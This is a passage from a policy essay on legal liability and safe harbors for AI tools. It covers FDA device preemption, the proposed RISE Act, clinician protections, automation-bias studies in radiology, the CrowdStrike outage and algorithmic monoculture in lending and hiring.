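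Companies also seem to have responded to the lower liability risk. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that after *Riegel*, approvals in high-risk product categories increased relative to those in low-risk ones. They also found that physicians changed how they used devices, which is consistent with liability moving from makers to physicians.

Supporters of the shield can point to more approvals as a benefit, but the new devices may have been better or worse than the old ones. None of this research estimates *Riegel*'s causal effect on injuries or recalls, so it can't show whether makers became less careful.

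Data on AI devices can't fill that gap. The FDA had authorized only 42 of them by the end of 2015, so there is little to compare from before *Riegel*. Comparing recalls of approved and cleared AI devices wouldn't work well either, because so few are approved. Those few may also be riskier to begin with, so a higher recall rate wouldn't show that their makers had been careless.

Galasso and Luo studied categories of medical devices that became the subject of mass lawsuits at some point. In a year without litigation, a company had a 37% chance of applying to sell a new device in such a category. During litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, that chance fell by about two-fifths. Applications from other companies selling the same kind of device also fell, by about half as much. But applications recovered after the litigation ended, companies did not file fewer patents, and the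 slowdown did not spread to other kinds of devices.

Devices introduced during or after litigation also appeared safer. A smaller share of the problems reported with them involved injury or death, and companies filed more safety-related patents while the cases were active. The researchers did not know how many patients used each device, and doctors may have avoided using devices with a bad reputation on the sickest patients. Still, Galasso and Luo make a reasonable case that liability delays some products without doing the broad damage to innovation that industry groups fear.

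They also found that makers can escape lawsuits without any legal shield if the public doesn't know about failures. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers in about 100 product categories report some problems in unpublished quarterly summaries. It received 5.8 million reports this way. Lawsuits became more likely as public reports increased, but not as unpublished reports did. A certifier of AI models that keeps failure reports confidential could weaken liability in the same way, even if the law leaves victims' rights intact.

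### What happened when makers lost protection

Rogers provides better evidence on moral hazard by studying makers who lost a legal defense. According to Rogers, the makers of many cleared Class II devices still had substantial protection from lawsuits in the 1990s, but makers of Class I devices had none because the FDA does not review those devices. When the FDA moved a device type such as ventilator tubing from Class II to Class I, its makers no longer needed clearance but became easier to sue.

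Rogers compared these device types with similar ones that the FDA did not reclassify at the time, and estimated that reclassification reduced reports of hospitalization by 61% to 71%. Deaths may have fallen by 40% to 70%, though each device type had averaged only 0.2 deaths a year before. The probability that a device type had a new patent emphasizing safety roughly doubled.

At the same time, more companies entered the market, and the prices of procedures using the devices fell by 32%. To see whether liability explained the safety gains, Rogers looked at a later group of devices that the FDA deregulated in 2015. Their makers had no legal protection left to lose, and the devices did not become detectably safer. If lighter regulation or more competition had caused the earlier gains, one would expect these devices to have become safer too.

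The improvements were also larger at large companies, which fits Shavell's point about firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause. Many AI device makers may be in that position, since many have only one product. Rogers suggests requiring smaller companies to carry liability insurance, so that insurers have a reason to check on them.

This is the most direct evidence from medicine that a compliance defense makes companies less careful. But it comes from simple, familiar devices, and the hazards of ventilator tubing are easier to predict than those of a model that reads brain scans. The main results also don't adjust the number of reported harms for how often doctors used each device, although the pattern held for 15 device types where Rogers could adjust for this.

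Rogers doesn't conclude that review is useless. When device types moved from Class III to Class II, where makers historically kept their legal defense, serious harm did not change significantly overall, but the preferred estimate pointed to more hospitalizations. By a rough calculation, reclassification stopped making safety worse once a device type had been around for about 30 years for a move to Class II, or 63 years for a move to Class I. The FDA authorized more than half of all AI devices between 2023 and 2025, so most of them have a safety record much shorter than 30 years.

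### Liability for suppliers of implant materials

The strongest evidence that liability can drive useful companies out of medicine comes from suppliers. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer. DuPont and other large suppliers could lose far more in court than they earned from implants, so they withdrew from the market. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compares implants that depended on such materials with other medical technologies and finds a large drop in innovation in those implants. The suppliers' own polymer patenting did not change significantly.

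Developers of general-purpose AI models could react the same way. Suppose a developer earns $50,000 a year from a small company that builds a diagnostic tool on its model. If patients harmed by the tool could sue the developer for millions, it might refuse to sell to medical companies. A safe harbor for the developer would keep the model available, and the company that built the tool could remain liable for testing it.

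But patients sued DuPont after the implant maker had gone bankrupt, and a shield for suppliers might have left them with nobody to sue. The study measured innovation, not safety, so it does not show whether the implants that never reached the market would have been good.

### Updates after approval

Approval covers a specific version of a device. Under the 1976 law, the maker of an approved device can't change its design, manufacturing or label in a way that affects safety without asking the FDA again, and the agency judges the change by largely the same criteria as the original. Makers filed 38,289 of these requests, known as supplements, between 1995 and 2020, compared with 888 new applications for premarket approval. Only 3,421 of the supplements were for significant design changes.

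This system works better for catheters than for AI models. If a hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly different images, a model that finds brain bleeds may start to miss some. The developer might fix the problem in a week by retraining the model, but patients would have to wait for the FDA to review the new version. But if the developer could update the model freely, the FDA's approval would soon refer to software that nobody was using.

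A developer can give the FDA a predetermined change control plan, which describes the updates it expects to make to a device. The FDA can review the plan along with the device. According to IntuitionLabs, guidance from December 2024 lets developers then make the planned changes without a new submission each time, and about 10% of new AI clearances in 2025 included such a plan. For example, a plan might let a developer retrain its brain-bleed detection model on scans from new hospitals, as long as each version finds at least as many bleeds as the last one, with no more false alarms, on a fixed set of test scans.

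It is unclear whether *Riegel* would protect a version released under such a plan. The developer could argue that the FDA approved the plan and required the developer to stay within its limits. A patient could reply that the Court granted protection because the FDA had examined the device itself, which it had not done for this version. A developer that broke its own plan would have a weaker case, since patients can sue over violations of FDA requirements. The question hardly matters for the great majority of AI devices, because they have FDA clearance, which gives their makers little immunity.

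Under a law that gave immunity to certified AI models, it would matter a great deal which versions of a model the certificate covered. A developer that found a flaw might leave it unfixed if the certificate covered only the tested version, because changing the model would end its protection. If the certificate covered every later version, the developer could make the model worse and stay protected. Extending protection to updates that pass tests set in advance would reduce both problems, but only for changes that the developer and the certifier had anticipated.

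Liability can delay fixes too. Lawyers advise device companies to be careful about redesigning a product during litigation, because plaintiffs may use the change as evidence that the original was defective. Galasso and Luo found that the number of new products stayed depressed until litigation ended, however long it lasted, which suggests that companies were waiting for the cases to end, not just taking time to develop something safer. A narrow rule that kept juries from treating a promptly issued software fix as proof of a defect could address this without protecting the developer from liability for the original flaw.

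A model can also get worse without any update, because the patients change. George Siontis, a cardiologist, and colleagues reviewed the public evidence on 903 AI devices and warned that a device tested in one country or region might not perform as well in another, according to RAPS (2025). A change control plan governs the developer's changes to the software, so someone still has to notice when the software no longer suits the patients. Ginsburg pointed out that *Riegel* left open the related question of whether approval protects the maker when evidence of a defect emerges only afterward.

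## Doctors and other professionals who rely on AI

Doctors who use a model every day may be the first people able to notice that it no longer suits their patients. A bill in Congress might give them more reason to check, because it would shield AI developers from lawsuits and leave the professional responsible. A legislature could instead protect doctors who rely on a recognized model. Studies of malpractice law offer some evidence of how doctors respond to legal protection. But people also stop checking a machine because they trust it, so it is hard to tell how much further a legal shield would reduce checking.

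### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. The bill would make AI developers immune from civil liability for errors their products make while a "learned professional" is using them to serve a client. The term covers people such as doctors and lawyers, who need a license, owe their clients a duty of care and use their own judgment. The developer of a chatbot that advises patients directly would get no protection.

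In return, the developer would have to publish two documents before releasing the product and keep them current. The model card describes the training data, the tests and their results, the intended uses, and the product's limitations and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including any hidden prompt and the guidance that human raters followed during training. The developer could black out trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would also have to tell professionals clearly what the product is suitable for and how it is known to fail.

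The immunity covers ordinary carelessness by the developer, but not recklessness or willful misconduct. Clients could also still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way in which the product fails. It would lose immunity only if the missing update causes harm after the deadline, although VentureBeat (2025) reported that missing the deadline is enough. Suppose a developer learns on June 1 that its model overlooks brain bleeds on images from one type of scanner. The bill gives it until July 1 to disclose the fault and does not require a fix. If a doctor relies on the model on June 15 and misses a bleed, the developer is probably still immune, unless a court finds that staying silent was reckless.

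Nobody would have to examine the model either. The developer writes its own model card, and a poor model qualifies for immunity if the developer describes it honestly. The card must be at least as rigorous as its industry peers' cards, so a thin card may be enough if every developer publishes one.

Lummis argued for the bill in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), a press release from her office. She says that developers now face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment. She denies that the bill grants blanket immunity, because developers must first give professionals the information they need to choose a tool. Licensed professionals would remain responsible for their own advice.

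This arrangement has some theoretical support. De Chiara and colleagues showed that holding only the user liable can be enough if everyone can see how reliable a system is. Model cards could make reliability visible, but not if developers choose flattering tests, since no outsider is required to repeat them.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's office on the draft, tentatively endorsed the bill. According to VentureBeat, the nonprofit's policy lead, Daniel Kokotajlo, was concerned that thirty days could be too long in a crisis, that companies might black out too much, and that a company could keep its specification secret by giving up the immunity. Any voluntary safe harbor that requires disclosure has this last problem, because the developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to stay out.

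The bill would have taken effect on December 1, 2025, but it was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*.

### Risks a professional cannot inspect

One objection to the bill is that it leaves professionals bearing risks they can't assess. One of its own findings is that limited transparency makes it hard for professionals to judge when to use an AI system. Lummis's answer is disclosure, but a model card mostly describes average performance. A doctor who reads that a model misses 5% of brain bleeds still doesn't know which ones it will miss. She can find out by reading every scan closely herself, but then the model saves her little time.

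Doctors may also be least likely to check an AI system's output when they most need to. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an AI system more as its output gets harder to verify, and explanations of the output do not consistently help.

The RISE Act would also leave some patients with nobody to sue. If a model makes an error that no reasonable doctor would have caught, the doctor isn't negligent and the developer is immune. Yet only the developer can prevent these errors, and De Chiara and colleagues found incentives weakest when neither party is liable.

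Supporters could reply that a professional is free to reject a model with a vague model card, and that without the shield developers might refuse to sell to doctors at all, as DuPont stopped selling materials for implants. Both points have some force. But a narrower shield that left developers liable for errors a careful professional could not have caught would at least partly address the second concern, and patients harmed by those errors could still be compensated.

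### Protecting the clinician instead

The reverse arrangement would protect a doctor who used a recognized model as directed and leave the developer open to lawsuits. This could make the doctor worse at catching errors, even though it sounds fairer to her. Suppose a model reports that a scan is clear and the doctor suspects a tumor. The law protects her if she accepts the model's result and it is wrong, but she has to defend her decision in court if she orders a biopsy that injures a healthy patient. The protection removes her legal reason to check the model's results and gives her a reason to ignore any problems she finds.

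If a model is usually right when it and a doctor disagree, discouraging doctors from overriding it will help patients on average. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes the tendencies to reject good advice from a machine and to accept bad advice. But a legal shield for following the model also applies when the doctor has good evidence that it is wrong.

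The nearest precedent is a safe harbor for doctors who follow clinical guidelines, an idea that dates from the 1980s. The states that tried it saw no apparent effect on malpractice claims, and their programs dwindled. Italy adopted a related rule in 2017. *The Impact on Healthcare Workers of Italian Law n. 24/2017 “Gelli–Bianco”* explains that health workers' criminal liability under the law depends partly on whether they followed guidelines from approved scientific institutions.

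Kachalia and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, reviewed 266 Oregon malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that a safe harbor would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only 1% of them.

One reason is that guidelines cover little of what patients sue over. *Modeling Risk and Reducing Liability Through Better Communication and Teamwork*, a collection of project summaries from AHRQ, the federal agency that funded the work, reports figures for a larger set of claims. Reviewers found an applicable guideline for only 133 of 907 claims, or about 15%. They judged that doctors could have avoided about 5% of the 907 claims by following guidelines.

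A shield for using an AI model might matter much more often. If a patient sues because a model missed a tumor, the shield would bear directly on the dispute, so we can't infer much about AI from the 1% figure.

The Oregon research also provides little evidence about vigilance, because the reviewers re-judged old cases and did not observe doctors working under a safe harbor. In a survey for the same project, 82% of responding health care providers expected to follow guidelines more closely under a safe harbor, and 72% expected liability to have less influence on their decisions. The respondents would benefit from the protection, but their predictions are believable. They are also not necessarily worrying, because guidelines often call for careful steps, such as ordering a test. A safe harbor that protects radiologists for accepting a model's output rewards deference, but one could instead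 reward care by requiring them to record their own readings before seeing the model's.

### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

The best evidence on full immunity comes from American military hospitals. Active-duty service members cannot sue for malpractice over care they receive on a base, but they can sue over care at a civilian hospital. Their dependents can sue in either case. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber used these differences to estimate how liability affects care.

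The researchers measured the gap in treatment between hospitals on and off base for active-duty patients, then compared it with the gap for patients who could sue in both places. They needed this second group because the hospitals may treat patients differently for reasons other than immunity. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many service members from care they couldn't sue over to care they could. Both methods suggested that immunity reduces inpatient spending by about 5%, and the researchers found no measurable harm to patients.

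The reduction was much larger for diagnostic tests. Patients who could not sue received 22% less testing, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), which summarizes an earlier version of the study covering nearly 12 million people.

A test is one way for a doctor to check her judgment, so immunity seems to have reduced checking. Since patients did no worse, many of the skipped tests were probably unnecessary. Supporters of safe harbors can reasonably cite this result. A doctor with legal protection might skip a second scan that would only confirm what a reliable model had already found, which would save money and spare the patient a procedure.

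But the study can't show that every missing test was unnecessary. It measured outcomes such as deaths and hospital readmissions, which depend on much besides the quality of care and may not change noticeably when doctors miss a few diagnoses. Service members are also healthier than most patients, and military doctors are more likely to be salaried, so they have less to gain from extra tests. These doctors were also practicing familiar medicine, while a doctor using a new AI model has much less experience to help her judge which checks she can safely skip.

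### Changing what the law expects

Immunity removes the penalty for careless treatment. A legislature or court can also change what counts as careless. Many states once judged a doctor's care against that of other doctors in the same area, and roughly 16 of them switched to a national standard between 1977 and 2005. Frakes and Jena (2015) studied what happened after these switches in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*

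In states where care had been worse than average, the switch raised the legal standard, and care improved. Avoidable hospitalizations fell by about 35% to 55%, depending on the method, and childbirth injuries to mothers fell by about 30% to 40%. In states where care had been better than average, the new standard was arguably lower, but care did not clearly get worse. In the version published in 2016, Frakes and Jena conclude more cautiously that quality may improve when the law requires better care.

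They also looked at caps on compensation for pain and suffering, which reduce the penalty for malpractice without changing the standard. Quality of care barely changed under the caps. That fits the wider literature. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020) discusses a review of 37 studies in which Mello and colleagues found no association between greater exposure to liability and better care.

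These results are less alarming for supporters of safe harbors than the worked example of a deployer that stops monitoring. That deployer pays damages itself, whereas most doctors have insurance, and Frakes and Jena note that premiums typically don't depend on a doctor's own claims record. Doctors still worry about their reputations and dislike being sued, but removing some of the financial penalty may not change their behavior much.

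The same evidence suggests that a law's instructions matter more than the size of its penalties. A rule specifying how doctors must check a model might improve care even if the penalty for breaking it were modest. It is less certain that doctors would keep checking if a safe harbor removed the requirement. Doctors in the states with better care already had good habits when the standard changed, but doctors using a new model may not yet have a habit of checking it.

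Even without a new statute, American malpractice law could protect doctors who rely on AI carelessly, because courts generally judge doctors by the customary practice of their profession. If most radiologists come to accept a model's results without checking them, a radiologist who does the same has a good argument that she met the standard. Malpractice law would then work much like HUD's defense for industry-standard models. The RISE Act would leave that law in place while also protecting the developer, so patients could be left without any claim if they were injured by carelessness common to the whole profession.

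### What wrong suggestions do to radiologists

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion in place of one's own careful judgment. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these supposed AI ratings were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

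| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying the percentages to ordinary practice because the AI system was simulated and the experiment included so many wrong suggestions. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

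*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the British breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and read them again with it six weeks later. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on points in the image 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. This drop of about 6% is much smaller than the drop in detection. Looking less may explain some of the missed cancers, but some readers probably looked at the right place and then trusted the AI's result.

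False alarms did less harm in this study. The readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the AI had flagged, compared with 21% when they read the same cases alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' view that readers may dismiss false alarms. Less experienced readers may find false alarms harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of one set of brain scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

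Even a doctor who reads an image correctly may not act on that reading. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested radiology residents with misleading AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where residents had chosen the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's care plan to match the AI's error. A safe harbor that only required a doctor to record her own reading first would not prevent this.

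Doctors can still do better with AI than without it. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women and detected cancer more accurately with AI. They spent more time examining the areas that contained lesions, but their total reading time was not detectably longer.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose an AI system misses 15 of every 100 cancers. At the rates Taib and colleagues measured, a radiologist would find about 11 of those 15 alone but only about 6 with the AI, a loss of 5. She still finds more cancers overall if the AI helps her find more than 5 extra among the other 85. A hospital could therefore be right to buy the system and still have a serious problem with the cancers the AI misses.

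### Separating trust from legal protection

None of these experiments varied the participants' legal position. No patient could sue over a test case, so a legal shield can't have caused the fall from 71% to 39%. The fall probably came mostly from trust in the AI, although the readers always worked without AI first, so the order may have mattered too.

For the same reason, the experiments don't show how well liability protects against automation bias. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit may read more carefully at work than in a study. To isolate the effect of a shield, researchers would have to compare shielded and unshielded doctors using the same AI system. Suppose doctors who face liability find 70% of certain cancers without AI, but 50% when they use an AI that has missed those cancers. If doctors with immunity find 45% using the same AI, trust in the AI would account for 20 points of the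 loss and immunity for five.

Experiments on accountability come closer to the question, but their results conflict. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots misleading automation during test flights in airline-style cockpits. Holding some pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable seem to have done better, though they may have been more careful people. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but holding students accountable eliminated the difference.

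Accountability may help people who know they need to check more than those who don't notice they have stopped. If so, a shield would do the most damage where doctors still distrust the model, because liability still gives them a reason to check it. Once they trust it completely, they may check so little that a shield would make little difference. This is a guess, but it agrees with the theory of De Chiara and colleagues, in which experts stop checking once a system is reliable enough, even though they are liable.

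People may also disagree with an AI less often when doing so takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment on people reviewing AI suggestions, participants who had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Losing legal protection for overriding a model is a much greater burden on a doctor than a few seconds of typing, so this kind of safe harbor could make automation bias considerably worse.

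### Testing a model where it is used

Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that radiologists need to learn to notice when a tool is failing on their own patients, because a model can get worse without any visible malfunction.

Approval doesn't guarantee that a tool will help patients. Computer-aided detection, an older technology that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, won approval in the United States, and hospitals adopted it widely. Later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. Pesapane blames both the software and the way radiologists evaluated and used it. Radiologists had no special immunity at the time, so ordinary malpractice liability evidently didn't solve the problem.

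A hypothetical example shows why results from one hospital may not carry over to another. A model that warns of sepsis catches 80% of cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of patients without sepsis. At the hospital where the developer tested it, 100 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis. It produces 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms are right. At a second hospital, only 20 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, so the model produces 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Nurses there see about six false alarms for every real one and may start to ignore them all, even though every number on the model card is accurate.

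The model may also miss more cases at the second hospital, perhaps because the laboratory there returns results more slowly. Suppose it misses 40% of sepsis cases instead of the promised 20%. A doctor who treats ten sepsis patients a year would see about four misses. But even a model that worked as promised would miss at least four out of ten in about one year in eight, so she could easily put the misses down to bad luck. A hospital group that pooled 500 cases would see about 200 misses where it expected 100, a difference too large to put down to chance.

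A law that leaves all responsibility with the individual professional puts it on someone who often can't detect a problem with the model. The hospital has the data and usually chooses the model. A safe harbor for doctors would be easier to defend if it applied only where the hospital regularly tested the model on its own patients and remained liable for failing to do so. Small hospitals would need help, since they have fewer cases to learn from and fewer people to analyze them.

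The RISE Act includes no such requirement, and it doesn't oblige a hospital that finds a fault to tell the developer. The developer's 30 days to update its documents begin only when it discovers the fault. A developer could therefore keep its immunity more easily by not looking hard for faults, unless ignoring the risk would be reckless.

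## When many organizations use the same system and it fails

A fault in a widely used model can simultaneously harm every organization that relies on it. Security software failed this way on July 19, 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and other organizations. No legal safe harbor rewarded these organizations for using CrowdStrike, but security rules and bank examiners may have pushed many of them toward the same few products, as critics expect a safe harbor to do.

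### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors a company's computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of attack.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to one of these files. In February 2024 the company had added a feature that was supposed to examine 21 pieces of information about a computer's activity, but the program supplied only 20. The mistake did no harm for months because the early files accepted any value for the 21st piece, so Falcon never tried to read it. The July 19 file required Falcon to check that piece, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist. CrowdStrike's checking tool had passed the file because it was also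 built on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21.

CrowdStrike puts every new version of Falcon for Windows through a Microsoft certification program. The tests use the files that are current at the time, so they could not catch a problem in a file that CrowdStrike wrote afterwards. A certificate for an AI model would have the same weakness if it covered the model but not the developer's later updates. The faulty file was not part of Falcon's AI models, so the outage is evidence about shared software in general.

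Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services. Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, estimated in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) that a quarter of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, suffered losses. It put the losses at about $143 million for each of the six airlines, but only $36 million in total for the 130 manufacturers.

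CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file within an hour and a half, but recovery took much longer. Many machines needed repair by hand, and some of the engineers who would normally have organized the work could not use their own computers. About 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online by July 29.

The outage also affected banks whose computers kept working. Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance and software, was trying to withdraw cash in Chicago that day. He recounts in *Talking to the Bank of England about systemic risk and systems engineering* that tellers at some of the largest banks could not serve customers, who went to smaller banks instead. Some of those banks soon ran out of cash. These are one person's anecdotes, but they show how a shared failure can overwhelm the alternatives customers would use if only one bank failed.

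### Whether regulators steered banks to the same product

McKenzie argues in *Why the CrowdStrike bug hit banks hard* that bank regulators helped create this dependence without ordering anyone to buy Falcon. American bank examiners share a handbook on information security, which tells banks to defend against malicious software and lists methods to consider. A bank typically hires consultants to write a risk analysis that will satisfy the examiner. The consultants recommend software that monitors every computer, and CrowdStrike's sales staff explain which of the examiner's concerns their product addresses.

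In its *Financial Services FAQ*, CrowdStrike marketed Falcon to financial companies as supporting compliance with the examiners' standards and meeting the payment card industry's requirement for malware protection.

But the handbook named no product, and banks could buy similar software from at least four companies. CrowdStrike did not dominate the world market either. The research firm IDC gave it 17.7% of sales in the year to June 2022, according to CrowdStrike's *IDC Worldwide Modern Endpoint Security Market Share Report, July 2021-June 2022*. By 2023 Microsoft was ahead with 25.8%. In McKenzie's account, sales strategy matters about as much as regulation, because the sellers divided the market by industry, so one product could be common in American banking without being common everywhere.

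The pattern of losses fits McKenzie's theory but does not prove it. Parametrix found that about three-quarters of the largest banking and health companies had direct losses, compared with 43% of retailers and wholesalers. Banks and hospitals face strict security rules, but they also have a lot to lose from hackers and might have bought such software anyway. Every airline was affected too, though bank examiners do not supervise airlines. FCA's *CrowdStrike outage*, a review by Britain's financial regulator, found that no sector was hit harder than others. But it covered only firms the agency regulates, so it can't show whether regulated industries fared worse than others.

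In *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, Raghavan and Schneier (2024) offer the rival explanation that companies sacrifice resilience for expediency. Backup systems cost money every year but are useful only in the rare year when the main one fails. A bank might therefore choose the same product as its competitors and keep no backup, even if no examiner ever visited.

Examiners probably had more influence on nearly every large bank's decision to have software of this kind than on the decision of so many to choose Falcon. A safe harbor for industry-standard models would push organizations harder toward the same product, because it would reward them for choosing a model that others already used. It would also take away legal claims, which the examiners' expectations did not do. Delta Air Lines, for example, canceled some 5,000 flights and hired a lawyer to seek $500 million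 from CrowdStrike and Microsoft, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Did Concentration Exacerbate the CrowdStrike Outage*.

Banks were not very watchful even with their own money at stake. *CrowdStrike outage spurs rethink on ‘critical’ vendors* reports that their risk teams had not generally considered CrowdStrike a critical supplier. One large bank's head of information security said that "we see them as utilities and never think of them going down". Trust in a familiar supplier was evidently enough to reduce scrutiny, as it was when Citigroup's executives ignored their AAA securities.

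### The same average loss with a different risk

Sharing a system can make a disaster far more likely even if the average loss stays the same. Suppose each of 100 firms has a 2% chance each year of a failure that costs it $10 million. The firms may use separate systems that fail independently, or they may share one system that, when it fails, fails for all of them.

| | Separate systems | One shared system |
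|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $20 million | $20 million |
| Chance of a year without any failure | 13% | 98% |
| Chance that ten or more firms fail in a year | About 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Loss if the shared system fails | Does not apply | $1 billion |

The shared system is no safer on average, but it looks safer most of the time. It has a two-in-three chance of running for 20 years without a failure, while the firms with separate systems would have about 40 failures in total over the same period. A legislature that granted protection to models with a good record could easily favor the shared system as a result.

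The averages are equal only if a failure costs the same whether or not other firms fail too. When one bank closes temporarily, its customers can go elsewhere, but they can't if most banks close at once. If failing together raised the cost to $15 million per firm, losses from the shared system would average $30 million a year. The shared system would then have to fail about a third less often than the separate ones to match their average loss.

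### Rejection by every lender

A shared model can also harm the same person repeatedly without any sudden breakdown. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of the applicants who would repay. If their errors are independent, all five reject a given good applicant 1 time in 100,000, but if they share one model, this happens 1 time in 10. The lenders make the same number of mistakes in both cases, but a shared model concentrates them on people who then can't borrow from any of the five.

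Computer scientists and philosophers call reliance on one algorithm across a field "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) trace the worry that monoculture excludes people largely to Kathleen Creel and her co-authors, including Bommasani et al. (2022) and Toups et al. (2023). They also cite Cathy O'Neil's account of Kyle Behm, a job applicant who was repeatedly rejected. Behm eventually learned that the employers all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for signs of a mental health condition.

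Lenders that use different models can still reject the same people. Suppose that 20,000 of 100,000 good applicants have short credit histories. Five lenders with five different models each reject half of that group and no other good applicants, so each has an error rate of 10%. Even if the lenders' errors within the group are independent, 625 people are rejected by all five. If errors were independent across all 100,000 applicants, that number would be one, and if the lenders shared a single model, it would be 10,000.

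Counting suppliers is therefore a poor way to measure this risk. A regulator would need to look at different lenders' decisions on the same applicants, count the people every lender rejected, and compare that count with the number expected if the lenders' errors were independent. No lender can do this alone, because each sees only its own decisions. The regulator would also need a way to tell which rejected applicants would have repaid, since lenders with accurate models should all reject those who would not.

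Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm need not exclude more people. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten go without whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. An applicant ranked second by one employer may get the next job, because the person ranked first has already taken one. More people get hired under separate algorithms only if every employer hires anyone who scores above a fixed cutoff, and then the number of jobs must somehow be larger when the algorithms are separate.

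This reply is strong for hiring but weaker for credit. A lender that finds more good borrowers can often raise the money to lend to them, so the number of loans isn't fixed the way the number of jobs is. The reply doesn't apply to medical diagnosis at all, since detecting one patient's cancer doesn't prevent another patient from being diagnosed.

In lending, separate models give wrongly rejected borrowers more chances, but they also give more chances to people who would default. If five lenders each wrongly approve 10% of the people who would default, and their errors are independent, 41% of those people can get a loan from at least one of them. If the lenders share a model, only 10% can.

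Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that employers sharing an algorithm are more likely to shut out an entire racial or other social group than employers using different ones. If every available algorithm ranked all members of one group or another at the bottom, employers that shared an algorithm would certainly shut out a group, while employers with different algorithms might not. If no algorithm were that biased, employers that shared one could not shut out a whole group, but employers with different algorithms still could through an unlucky combination of rankings. The researchers don't think either assumption is obviously more realistic.

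### How a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that decision-makers can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm. This can happen even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each would have used alone and never fails unexpectedly.

In an invented example, two firms take turns hiring one person each from the same three applicants. One applicant is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. A hiring algorithm ranks the outstanding applicant first 70% of the time and last otherwise. Each firm's own recruiters rank her first 60% of the time and last otherwise, but the two teams make their mistakes independently.

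If both firms use the algorithm, the candidate gets a job 70% of the time. When the first firm overlooks her, the second does too, because it has the same ranking. If both firms rely on their recruiters, the second firm has a separate chance to notice her, and she gets a job 84% of the time. The two firms together choose better without the algorithm, even though a firm hiring alone would choose better with it.

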